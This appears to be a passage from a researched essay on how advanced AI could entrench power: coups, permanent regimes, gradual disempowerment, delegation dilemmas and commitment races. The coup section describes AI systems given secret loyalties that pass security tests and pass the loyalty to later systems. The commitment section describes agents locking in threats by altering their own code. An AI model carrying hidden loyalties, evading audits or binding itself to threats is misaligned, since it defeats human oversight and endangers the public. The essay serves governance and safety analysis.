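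These threats to a ruler are easy to underrate if one looks at them separately. Suppose that in any year a dictator has a 3 per cent chance of dying, a 4 per cent chance of losing his security forces, a 2 per cent chance of falling to strikes and a 1 per cent chance of falling to foreigners. If the chances simply add up and never change, his average time in power depends on which threats remain:

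| Remaining threats | Yearly chance of losing power | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10% | 10 years |
| All except death | 7% | 14 years |
| Strikes and foreigners | 3% | 33 years |
| Foreigners | 1% | 100 years |
| None | 0% | No limit |

The numbers are invented, but the second row is consistent with Sandberg's estimate. Ending ageing gives this dictator only about four more years while the other threats remain. If he had already removed those threats, he would rule for 33 years on average before dying, and ending ageing would remove that limit. Sandberg's finding is therefore weak evidence about a world with automated armies.

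### Coups that need few accomplices

The need for human help also protects governments from coups. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that a coup is mostly a coordination game among soldiers. Each soldier wants above all to avoid fighting on the losing side, so plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. A plotter with an automated army would not have to convince soldiers that the coup was succeeding.

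*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy. Davidson discusses the paper in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

The most straightforward way for a head of state or a general to become impossible to remove is to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Today, officers can refuse an illegal order, so an elected leader who wants to cancel an election has to worry that they will. He would not have that worry if he replaced them with systems that obeyed even his illegal orders.

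A developer could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems. The systems would pass security tests and behave normally until the coup. If they helped design later systems, they could build in the same loyalty, and it might reach the army years after anyone last checked for it. A plotter might not need many of these systems, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

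The remaining danger is that a few people inside an AI company or a government might have exclusive access to systems far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They could gather power for some time before openly breaking any law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt rules against using AI for coups and make sure even their own senior staff cannot bypass them. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced capabilities among several groups, so that no one has exclusive access. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

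Buying from several suppliers can lower or raise the risk of a coup. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. If a coup needs all three suppliers' systems, the chance that it is possible is about 1 in 8,000. If any one supplier's systems are enough, the chance is 14 per cent, nearly three times as high as with a single supplier. A government would therefore have to divide its forces so that the other parts could stop any one of them.

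Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and armies still consist mostly of people. A plotter would also take an enormous risk, because he would have to trust machines capable of seizing a country to hand it over to him afterwards, when no human soldiers could force them to. But that risk might not reassure anyone else, because if he misjudged the machines, they could end up in charge.

### How a regime might last for millions of years

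A successful coup would not by itself create a permanent regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could create one. They argue that this would be feasible but do not claim that anyone is likely to do it.

A long-lived regime has to keep its aims from changing as successors reinterpret them. Writing preserves too little to prevent this. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. An AI that had spent a long time asking a regime's founders about borderline cases could answer such questions for them, and so could a computer copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one.

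Computers can keep such a mind intact by storing several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A meteorite could destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would also have to spread its copies around the world.

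Keeping data intact is easier than keeping an agent loyal. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI system pursues the aims its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant regime would face a simpler version of it. The regime would need systems only about as capable as people, which could be slow and expensive because the regime could ban competitors. It could also tolerate systems whose values differed slightly from its founders'.

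Loyal systems might still change their aims as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could reset them often to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, tell each the facts in a different order, and compare their answers. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the systems' aims, the regime could keep that argument from them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no new questions came up.

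The regime would also have to survive disasters and enemies. An eruption or asteroid impact that darkened the sky for years would matter little to machines running on nuclear power. The regime could guard against enemies by assigning a loyal AI to watch each person. At the 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power roughly comparable to a human brain, this would cost about $88,000 per person a year, several times the world's average income. The authors expect computing to become much cheaper, and note that its price has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.

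Their conclusion applies only to a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. They consider the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. To last trillions of years, it would have to spread into space and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they still think a society that stable is more likely than not to be possible, and they put the chance at 20 per cent or more.

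A regime would not need all of this at the start. It might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to extend its security to centuries. Its subjects might therefore never see a moment when it became permanent.

### Would it really last?

A regime would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse to about 1 in 10 million to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million years. No human institution has a record long enough to show that this is possible, so the claim that a regime could do it rests on engineering arguments about machines that do not exist. But a regime can fall far short of that standard and still be permanent for practical purposes. One with a yearly chance of collapse of 1 in 1,000 would last a thousand years on average, which is dozens of generations.

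Holden Karnofsky argues in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history because AI might transform the world and then lock parts of it in place. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in one of the two weakest points in that argument and identifies competition as the main reason to doubt it. He considers the other weak point, whether AI would change the world very quickly or very much, more important. He thinks that even if lock-in turned out to be impossible, this century would still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

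Karnofsky admits that his treatment of lock-in was thin, and *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the technical argument. Karnofsky expects technology to weaken most causes of change, including death, generational turnover, and the difficulty of controlling a large country. But a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. He says this threat might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the great powers divided up the galaxy and agreed to leave one another alone, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

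If competition continued, a regime could not safely use the most reliable methods of keeping its aims fixed, because a government that bans new ideas and better AI falls behind rivals that don't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by assuming that the regime is already dominant, but their argument then depends on how it became dominant. A strong defensive advantage, which Assadi counts as a way to escape competition, would protect a tyrant's territory as well as a free country's, so no one could liberate his subjects from outside.

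Continued competition might not keep the future open either. Karnofsky thinks it might fill the galaxy with hard-working, aggressive beings that do little except strive for resources. He distinguishes this from a future of "true dynamism", in which events stay unpredictable. People might have to deliberately protect that kind of future from both permanent rulers and competition.

Factions within the regime could also bring change. If several people seized power together, each would have reason to fear the others, as partners in a coup often do now. But they might agree on a division of power and build machines to enforce it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of a single ruler could also come into conflict, because human aims are partly selfish and each copy might pursue its own happiness. They think newly designed AI systems would be easier to keep united than copies of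 people.

Another argument is that if societies have even a small, fixed chance each year of becoming permanently stable, nearly all of them eventually will. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the cumulative chance passes 63 per cent after a thousand years. The argument is weakest in assuming that the yearly chance stays fixed. People who understood the danger could lower it over time, and if they halved it every century from that starting point, the cumulative chance would stay below about 20 per cent however much time passed.

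### Protecting a good constitution

The same methods could also preserve institutions worth keeping. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a society might make itself stable against everything except changes it endorses, such as the results of elections or moral reflection. They note that a society could prevent revolution and still let its population change the system by voting. A loyal army of machines could defend the right to vote as easily as it could defend a dictator, and a democracy would be safer if its soldiers could not be persuaded to join a coup.

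Some constitutions already try to make certain rules permanent. Germany's forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. But people still have to enforce such rules, and they can stop if they come to find them intolerable. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. If machines had enforced a similar rule with no expiry date, later generations could not have escaped it by voting, however many of them saw slavery as a crime.

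A constitution that protects the means of changing it avoids the worst of this, but it cannot allow every change. It has to stop a majority from voting to end elections, and someone has to decide whether a proposed change would do so. An AI making that decision, having learned what "democracy" meant from people in the 2030s, might rule out a better form of government that nobody had yet imagined. The technology is the same in both cases, but they differ in how much the founders allow to be changed and whether the machines would obey a vote against the people in office.

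### The price of a singleton

Bostrom's singleton, a single highest authority for the whole world, could end arms races and stop anyone from making the weapons described in the previous section. To do so, it would need most of the powers that would keep it in office. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a dominant institution could survive only if it kept others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, and leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. Preventing each of these also helps to solve one of the problems for which Bostrom wants a singleton, so one could not take away its power to entrench itself without also weakening its ability to solve those problems.

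A singleton has no neighbours, so its subjects would also lose the help from abroad that people under bad governments have had. Khomeini led a revolt in Iran from France, but an exile from a singleton would have no other country to lead one from. For a ruler who has already dealt with the other threats in the table above, a singleton removes the last one.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic that holds elections for as long as it lasts. But if its armed forces obeyed the incumbents instead of the election result, its citizens could not correct that later without the incumbents' consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI may be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. As long as a government needs human soldiers and officials, they can demand limits on its power in return for their service, but it has little reason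 to accept such limits once it no longer needs them.

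## Competition that replaces people in the economy and the state

People could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a dictator. Suppose an insurance company lets AI settle small claims because a rival does so and charges less. A few years later AI also sets the premiums, then manages the investments, and eventually the directors approve plans they have no time to check. Nobody at the company wanted this result, but each step saved money, and refusing would have lost the company customers to its rivals. If ministries and armies handed decisions to AI in the same way, a country might keep its elections and its laws while its people had little effect on what happened.

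In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in detail. They observe that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They argue that AI that took over the work would weaken both. This is a projection, since no country has yet had AI that could replace people in nearly all work.

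### The economy, culture and the state

Most people get their income from wages, and spending it gives them influence over what firms produce. Earlier machines took over some tasks but left others that only people could do, so displaced workers could move to those. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do those tasks too. A firm that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals. As wages shrank, households would make up a smaller share of firms' sales, and firms would earn more by serving one another and the owners of AI.

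Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Songs, religions and political ideas have so far spread only through human minds, so an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out. AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, so harmful ideas could persist without that check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how something similar could happen in ordinary work. People who work with AI may come to express values that are not their own. If such teams are still more efficient than people working alone, they will win the work, and more and more of it will stop reflecting what people value. The paper distinguishes this from merely deferring to AI, which does no harm when, for example, a driver follows correct directions to a place she wants to go.

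A state that no longer needed human soldiers, officials or taxpayers could ignore its citizens with few consequences, and might do so without intending to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will remove it for sound economic reasons. People would keep their votes and formal authority but would no longer make the decisions.

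### Why correcting it late is harder

When one of these systems goes wrong, people usually correct it with another. Governments regulate firms, the press exposes governments, and workers strike against both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks would weaken together. Companies with more money can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Public opinion affects what voters ask for, and governments write the rules under which companies make money.

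The state could replace lost wages by taxing the owners of AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of looking after people from the economy to the state. Someone who used to have both a wage and a vote would then have only the vote. But the automation that took the wage also makes the state less dependent on its citizens, just as they become more dependent on it.

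Late correction is harder than early correction because people lose bargaining power as the government comes to depend less on their taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A strike that stops half of that costs it $40. If automation later reduces people's contribution to $10, the same strike costs it $5. The public may be just as large and even angrier, but it has much less to withhold. People can bargain for a law that gives every citizen a share of the profits from AI while their contribution is still $80, but can only ask for one once it has fallen to $10.

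No clear event marks the point at which it becomes too late to coordinate. Scientists can detect violations of a treaty against CFCs by measuring the air, but each step in replacing people is small and legal, and often improves a service. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that include tracking how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing revenue from AI. A country that adopted such measures alone could fall behind, so countries would need to coordinate on these too.

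### Delegating without checking

The same problem can arise among ordinary users of AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people deciding how carefully to check an AI system's output. They can choose among five strategies. They may accept a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it themselves, develop the work together with the AI, audit each output before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept whatever the system produces unless an error is obvious. Users move between strategies as they gain or lose trust, notice errors, and find checking more or less tiresome.

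For society as a whole, Hila reduces this to a prisoner's dilemma between checking and delegating. He assumes that a person does best by delegating while others check, next best if everyone checks, worse if everyone delegates, and worst by checking alone. He also gives an equation for the value of delegating when n people do it:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to produce them, and r is the benefit a person gets from each additional person who uses the same method. Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

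A made-up example shows how this can become a trap. It leaves out r for now and scores people who check by the same ratio of quality to effort. Checking takes 4 units of effort and delegating takes 2. Quality is 10 while most people check. Once most people delegate, quality falls to 4 for those who delegate and to 6 for a person who still checks, because she has to build on everyone else's mistakes.

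| | Most others check | Most others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| You check | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| You delegate | 5 | 2 |

Delegating has the higher payoff in both columns, so everyone delegates and gets 2 instead of the 2.5 they would get if everyone checked. If a common method is worth an extra 1 to each person once everyone delegates, they get 3 each and the dilemma disappears. Whether mass delegation is a trap therefore depends on how quickly quality falls compared with the savings. Hila assumes the ranking of payoffs that produces the dilemma and offers no data on it. In his equation, quality also falls from the first user on, although he writes that it may rise at first.

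Three collective outcomes could be stable for a time. In "delegation lock-in", careful people stop checking because they can't keep pace with those who don't check. In a mixed outcome, enough people keep checking to prevent lock-in, either because they want to understand their work or because their colleagues expect it. In the third, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources, and enforce this with audits and penalties. Small groups may not need penalties. Hila models their choice of norms as a milder game in which members do best by matching one another, so discussion may be enough.

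He does not think delegation lock-in has to be permanent. Undetected errors may pile up until nobody can tell good products from bad ones, which would give people a reason to change, though by then fewer of them may know how to check.

### Workers that competition can redesign

Competition could also change what the workers want. Assadi imagines an economy in which digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Their owners could copy and edit them, and would make more copies of the best performers. Over time these minds might become more focused, more devoted to their jobs, or more afraid of doing them badly. They might also lose traits that didn't help. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they would lose conscious experience because it contributed nothing to their work.

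A trait can spread through a workforce even if its advantage is very small. Suppose one worker in a thousand cares about nothing except its job, and that this makes owners copy it 1 per cent more often in each round. Such workers would make up half the workforce after about 700 rounds, which is less than two years at one round a day. This requires that the trait affects performance, that copies inherit it, and that nobody selects against it.

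The resulting workers would probably approve of the result. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that the agents at the end of almost any process are likely to find their world reasonable, so he judges a future by whether anyone chose it beforehand. If workers' goals drifted, an owner could reset them to an earlier version, but under competition that would mean replacing them with less productive workers. Resetting helps only if rivals do it too or cannot exploit the difference in productivity.

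### Assadi's lower bound

This is one example of Assadi's evolutionary future, which competition produces although almost no one would have chosen it. If such a future is unavoidable without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

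With the invented values 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi uses the formula to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility, not to argue for a particular figure. Someone who accepts 0.7 and 0.6 but thinks the risk is below 1 per cent must be about 98 per cent sure that defence will have a strong advantage.

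The second and third values must be conditional probabilities, because the mistrust that prevents a world government would probably also prevent treaties. Multiplying three separate guesses could therefore give too low a result. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI doesn't seize power first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one of these assumptions fails, Assadi's correction lowers the bound from 0.21 to 0.189.

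The most questionable assumption is that there is no fourth way out, because competition might simply stay weak. Assadi notes that many practices are widespread although they seem to put countries at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer, and he thinks they could become more competitive by relaxing the rules. He gives two reasons why competition may not stay weak. Income per person cannot rise forever if there is a limit to the wealth that people can get from fixed resources, and a growing population could then bring it back down to subsistence. Technology also currently changes too fast for competition to eliminate practices that do badly, but competition would eliminate them if the change slowed down. Neither reason has much bearing on the next few decades, so the formula is better suited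 to the very long run than to the delegation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Assadi is also unsure that anyone could do much about it. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop the competition may not achieve much.

### What firms delegate today

AI companies report the most rapid delegation, in their own work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that OpenAI has an automated "research intern" that can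 do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

Results from outside tests are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

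Most of the economy is moving more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey is independent of the AI laboratories, but it advises companies on adopting AI. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Some of the work evidently still has to wait for people, which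 limits delegation for now but also gives firms a reason to eliminate the delay.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This may be an early sign that firms are hiring fewer beginners because AI can do their work, although the gap alone does not prove that AI is the cause.

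The argument is about whether people could still overrule the systems or do without them, and none of these figures measures that. A programmer who accepts AI-written code gives up very little if she could have written it herself. But if her company stops hiring beginners, in twenty years it may have no one who can write the code without AI.

### Could people take back control?

AI that follows instructions leaves somebody in charge. If shareholders can order a company's AI to stop, and voters can dismiss the minister who directs a department's AI, delegating to AI resembles hiring a large, very capable staff. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI obey its owner does not determine what the owner will ask it to do. An executive who told the AI to keep human workers would raise her company's costs, and her shareholders or competitors would punish her for it.

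That reply works well for a single firm but less well for a government, which can impose the same rule on every firm in its territory. The government would then have to worry about other countries. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 10 per cent a year while the other grows at 8 per cent because it protects human workers. After 30 years, the first is about 1.7 times as large as the second. The slower country can accept this gap if its defences are secure, but otherwise it may feel that it can't.

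Taxes and laws might also protect people who no longer have any bargaining power as workers. For example, suppose wages are 60 and profits are 40 in an economy of 100, and automation makes the economy five times as large but reduces wages to 50. If the state taxes the 450 of profits at 20 per cent and gives the money to workers, they have 140, more than twice what they had before, but their share of the economy still falls from 60 to 28 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer meet their basic needs. In this example, the difference between the two depends on the tax. Without it workers would have only 50, and the owners, who keep the other 360, have a reason to want it repealed.

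Laws like this can last. Retired people live on pensions that workers pay for, and they can vote out governments that threaten those pensions. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one, although many other governments funded by oil have little need of their citizens' consent. These examples suggest that rights are fairly durable if they are in place before the money arrives. But pensioners have working children, and Norway still needs Norwegian soldiers, teachers and engineers. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people, so there is no direct evidence of whether rights would last in one that could.

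In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that the public would let matters go so far. He argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. These scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as money buying political influence, but leave out feedback that would reduce it, such as public resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in different places. The European Union, for example, has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States.

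Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops. This could happen before the AI arrives. If a prediction of disempowerment alarmed enough people, their reaction might then keep it from coming true.

His objection is a convincing reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. He acknowledges that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues had already considered the reply that people would notice and coordinate. They think noticing is not enough, because anyone who stops delegating while others continue still loses to them.

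Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. If the unrest came after the government had stopped needing workers or soldiers, the government could wait for it to end.

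## Threats that cannot be withdrawn

Deals between rival states can fail because neither side can bind itself to keep them, but the ability to make binding commitments can also cause trouble. A threat is more persuasive when its maker cannot withdraw it, so each side in a dispute has a reason to make its threat irrevocable. If both do, they may have to carry out threats that neither wanted to carry out.

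### The game of chicken

The standard model is the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can yield by swerving or stand firm by driving on. A's payoff comes first:

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A stands firm | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do, so the game has two stable outcomes. In both, one driver yields and the other stands firm, and each driver prefers the outcome in which the other yields.

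In another equilibrium, each driver chooses at random. If B stands firm with probability p, A averages 3 − 2p by yielding and 4 − 14p by standing firm. These are equal when p is 1/12, so each driver stands firm one time in twelve, and they crash in 1 of 144 encounters. Over a hundred independent encounters, the chance of at least one crash is about 50 per cent. Each driver averages 2.83 per encounter.

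Suppose that two drivers who both stood firm could stop just short of a collision and choose again. If they behaved as before, they would crash only once in about 20,700 encounters. But standing firm the first time would be the better choice whatever the other driver did, so both would do it, and the second choice would carry the old risk of 1 in 144. A chance to back down makes crashes rarer only if the standoff lowers each driver's payoff by more than about 1.8, enough to discourage bluffing. The chance to back down does help with mistakes, because a driver who realises that the other cannot stop can still swerve and get 1 instead of −10.

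Now suppose a driver can throw his steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. The other driver has to yield, so the first gets 4. If both can do this, each will want to do it first. Suppose they are equally quick, and one time in ten both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it. If both race, each averages 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.25, compared with 2.83 if both wait and play the ordinary game.

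| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2.83, 2.83 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 1.25, 1.25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race, and they crash in one encounter in ten. Even if they never crashed, they would average only 2.5 each, because in each encounter one would get 4 and the other 1.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. He considers agents that judge each choice only by its expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because resisting would leave it worse off, and it makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. It therefore gains by committing before its rivals do.

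An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, but an agent that commits without knowing of it does not, even if the rival committed first. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have learned much about one another or thought carefully about the consequences.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet and cannot avoid a war. Both ideas could be reasonable. Suppose two systems, A and B, have to divide 100 units of a resource, B has no use for more than 50, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The Nash solution, a standard rule for fair division, maximizes the product of their gains and gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each the same fraction of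 the most it could gain, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to fight for 67 and B for 50, their demands add up to 117, more than the 100 units available.

People rarely face this problem in so pure a form, because they can usually change their minds. Kokotajlo thinks an AI system could bind itself permanently by altering its own code. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could let countries commit irrevocably to retaliating, even when doing so would hurt them too. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), points out that people who make threats usually have no legal way to arrange to be imprisoned if they don't carry them out. It also notes that enforceable contracts have greatly helped trade, so a ban on all binding commitments would sacrifice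 those benefits.

A shared norm about which commitments are acceptable would have to be in place before agents make their first commitments. An agent that has irrevocably bound itself to a demand cannot adopt the norm later, even if it comes to agree with it. It is therefore too late for a norm once agents have made incompatible commitments, which may happen years before anyone notices a conflict. Announcing a norm in advance could encourage agents to commit themselves just before it took effect.

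### Automated nuclear retaliation

The closest historical example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". A country's threat to retaliate after its own destruction is hard to believe, since its leaders may be dead and revenge would not benefit the survivors. Automating the retaliation makes the threat more credible.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes the system based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station then lost contact with the general staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would transmit a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and signal the missiles below to launch. In November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test in which one of these rockets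 relayed a launch order to a long-range missile, which took off 40 minutes after the rocket did.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Blair says a small team still had to carry out some mechanical steps. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that one Soviet general said his country had explored a fully automatic trigger but abandoned it as too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said the military had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009), a summary of a *Wired* article, says the system passed launch authority to a person in a bunker. There is good evidence that the Soviet Union greatly reduced the number of people needed to retaliate,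 but not that it eliminated the need for them.

The United States relied more on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter is an odd example of a commitment race, because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a threat cannot influence an enemy who doesn't know about it. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* article, in which two Soviet insiders said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. If so, Perimeter made retaliating against a false warning less likely. But it also created a new risk, and a RAND paper treats a false signal from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an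 accidental nuclear war. Perimeter was less binding than throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, since by most accounts people had to switch it on.

### AI systems that faithfully serve their owners

Stefan Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even AI systems that did exactly what their owners wanted could clash in this way. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments came close to nuclear war even though they regarded it as a catastrophe and each would probably have preferred to surrender completely. Torges doubts that superhuman intelligence on both sides would have guaranteed a peaceful outcome.

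One obstacle to agreement is that many deals can be better for both sides than fighting, but each side prefers a different one. A system might refuse an unfair offer, even if this leads to war, because it or its developers had committed it to refusing such offers to avoid exploitation. The other is that systems may start with different beliefs about each other. If one believes its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, neither will back down. Such differences could come from accidents of training, and negotiation might not remove them.

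Torges expects the danger to be greater between systems that different developers have trained separately. As an analogy, he cites experiments in which one person offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western students were usually 42 to 48 per cent, but those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People apparently learn different ideas of a fair offer from those around them. The experiments are weak evidence about AI, but they show that intelligent negotiators do not all arrive at the same standard of fairness.

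More capable systems might not be able to settle the matter later. A and B would have to bargain again over which of the two rules to use for dividing the 100 units, because the choice decides who gets the extra 17. If they tried to agree on a method for choosing the rule, they would have the same dispute.

It is also unclear whether openness would help. Clifton's agenda notes that if a country watches its rival closely, it will probably notice the rival building a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to commit themselves at the same time. But openness also gives each country more reason to commit itself, because a commitment can only make a rival back down if the rival knows about it.

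### Commitments that depend on the other side

Making commitments revocable is an obvious remedy, but AI systems may prefer unconditional ones because a rival could exploit their willingness to back down. Suppose a system commits itself to demand 60 per cent of a resource unless it finds that its rival has made an incompatible demand. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival who knew this could demand more than the remaining 40 per cent and wait for the system to give way.

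A better kind of conditional commitment punishes anyone who does not match it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can use the instruction "cooperate if the other player's instruction is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If both use it, neither gains by switching to another. In chicken, two drivers could similarly each commit to yield only if the other had made the same commitment, and get 3 each. But *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why players of chicken may not agree on any particular deal. If each expects the other to yield, each expects to get 4 without a deal and will turn down 3.

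A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties bargain so that none of them ends up worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. They can therefore adopt it without settling who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who would normally choose between sending an army to demand the desert and using it only to defend the country. Instead, the countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, to send only a political leader if they want to make a demand, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

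| | Result with armies | Real result without armies | Payoffs the representatives use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choices as before, so they should make the same demands, but a war becomes a harmless quarrel. If each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out in one case in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The pretence matters because representatives who knew that a quarrel was harmless would always demand the desert. A country that expected its rival to back down would then get 1 instead of 2, and would reject the scheme.

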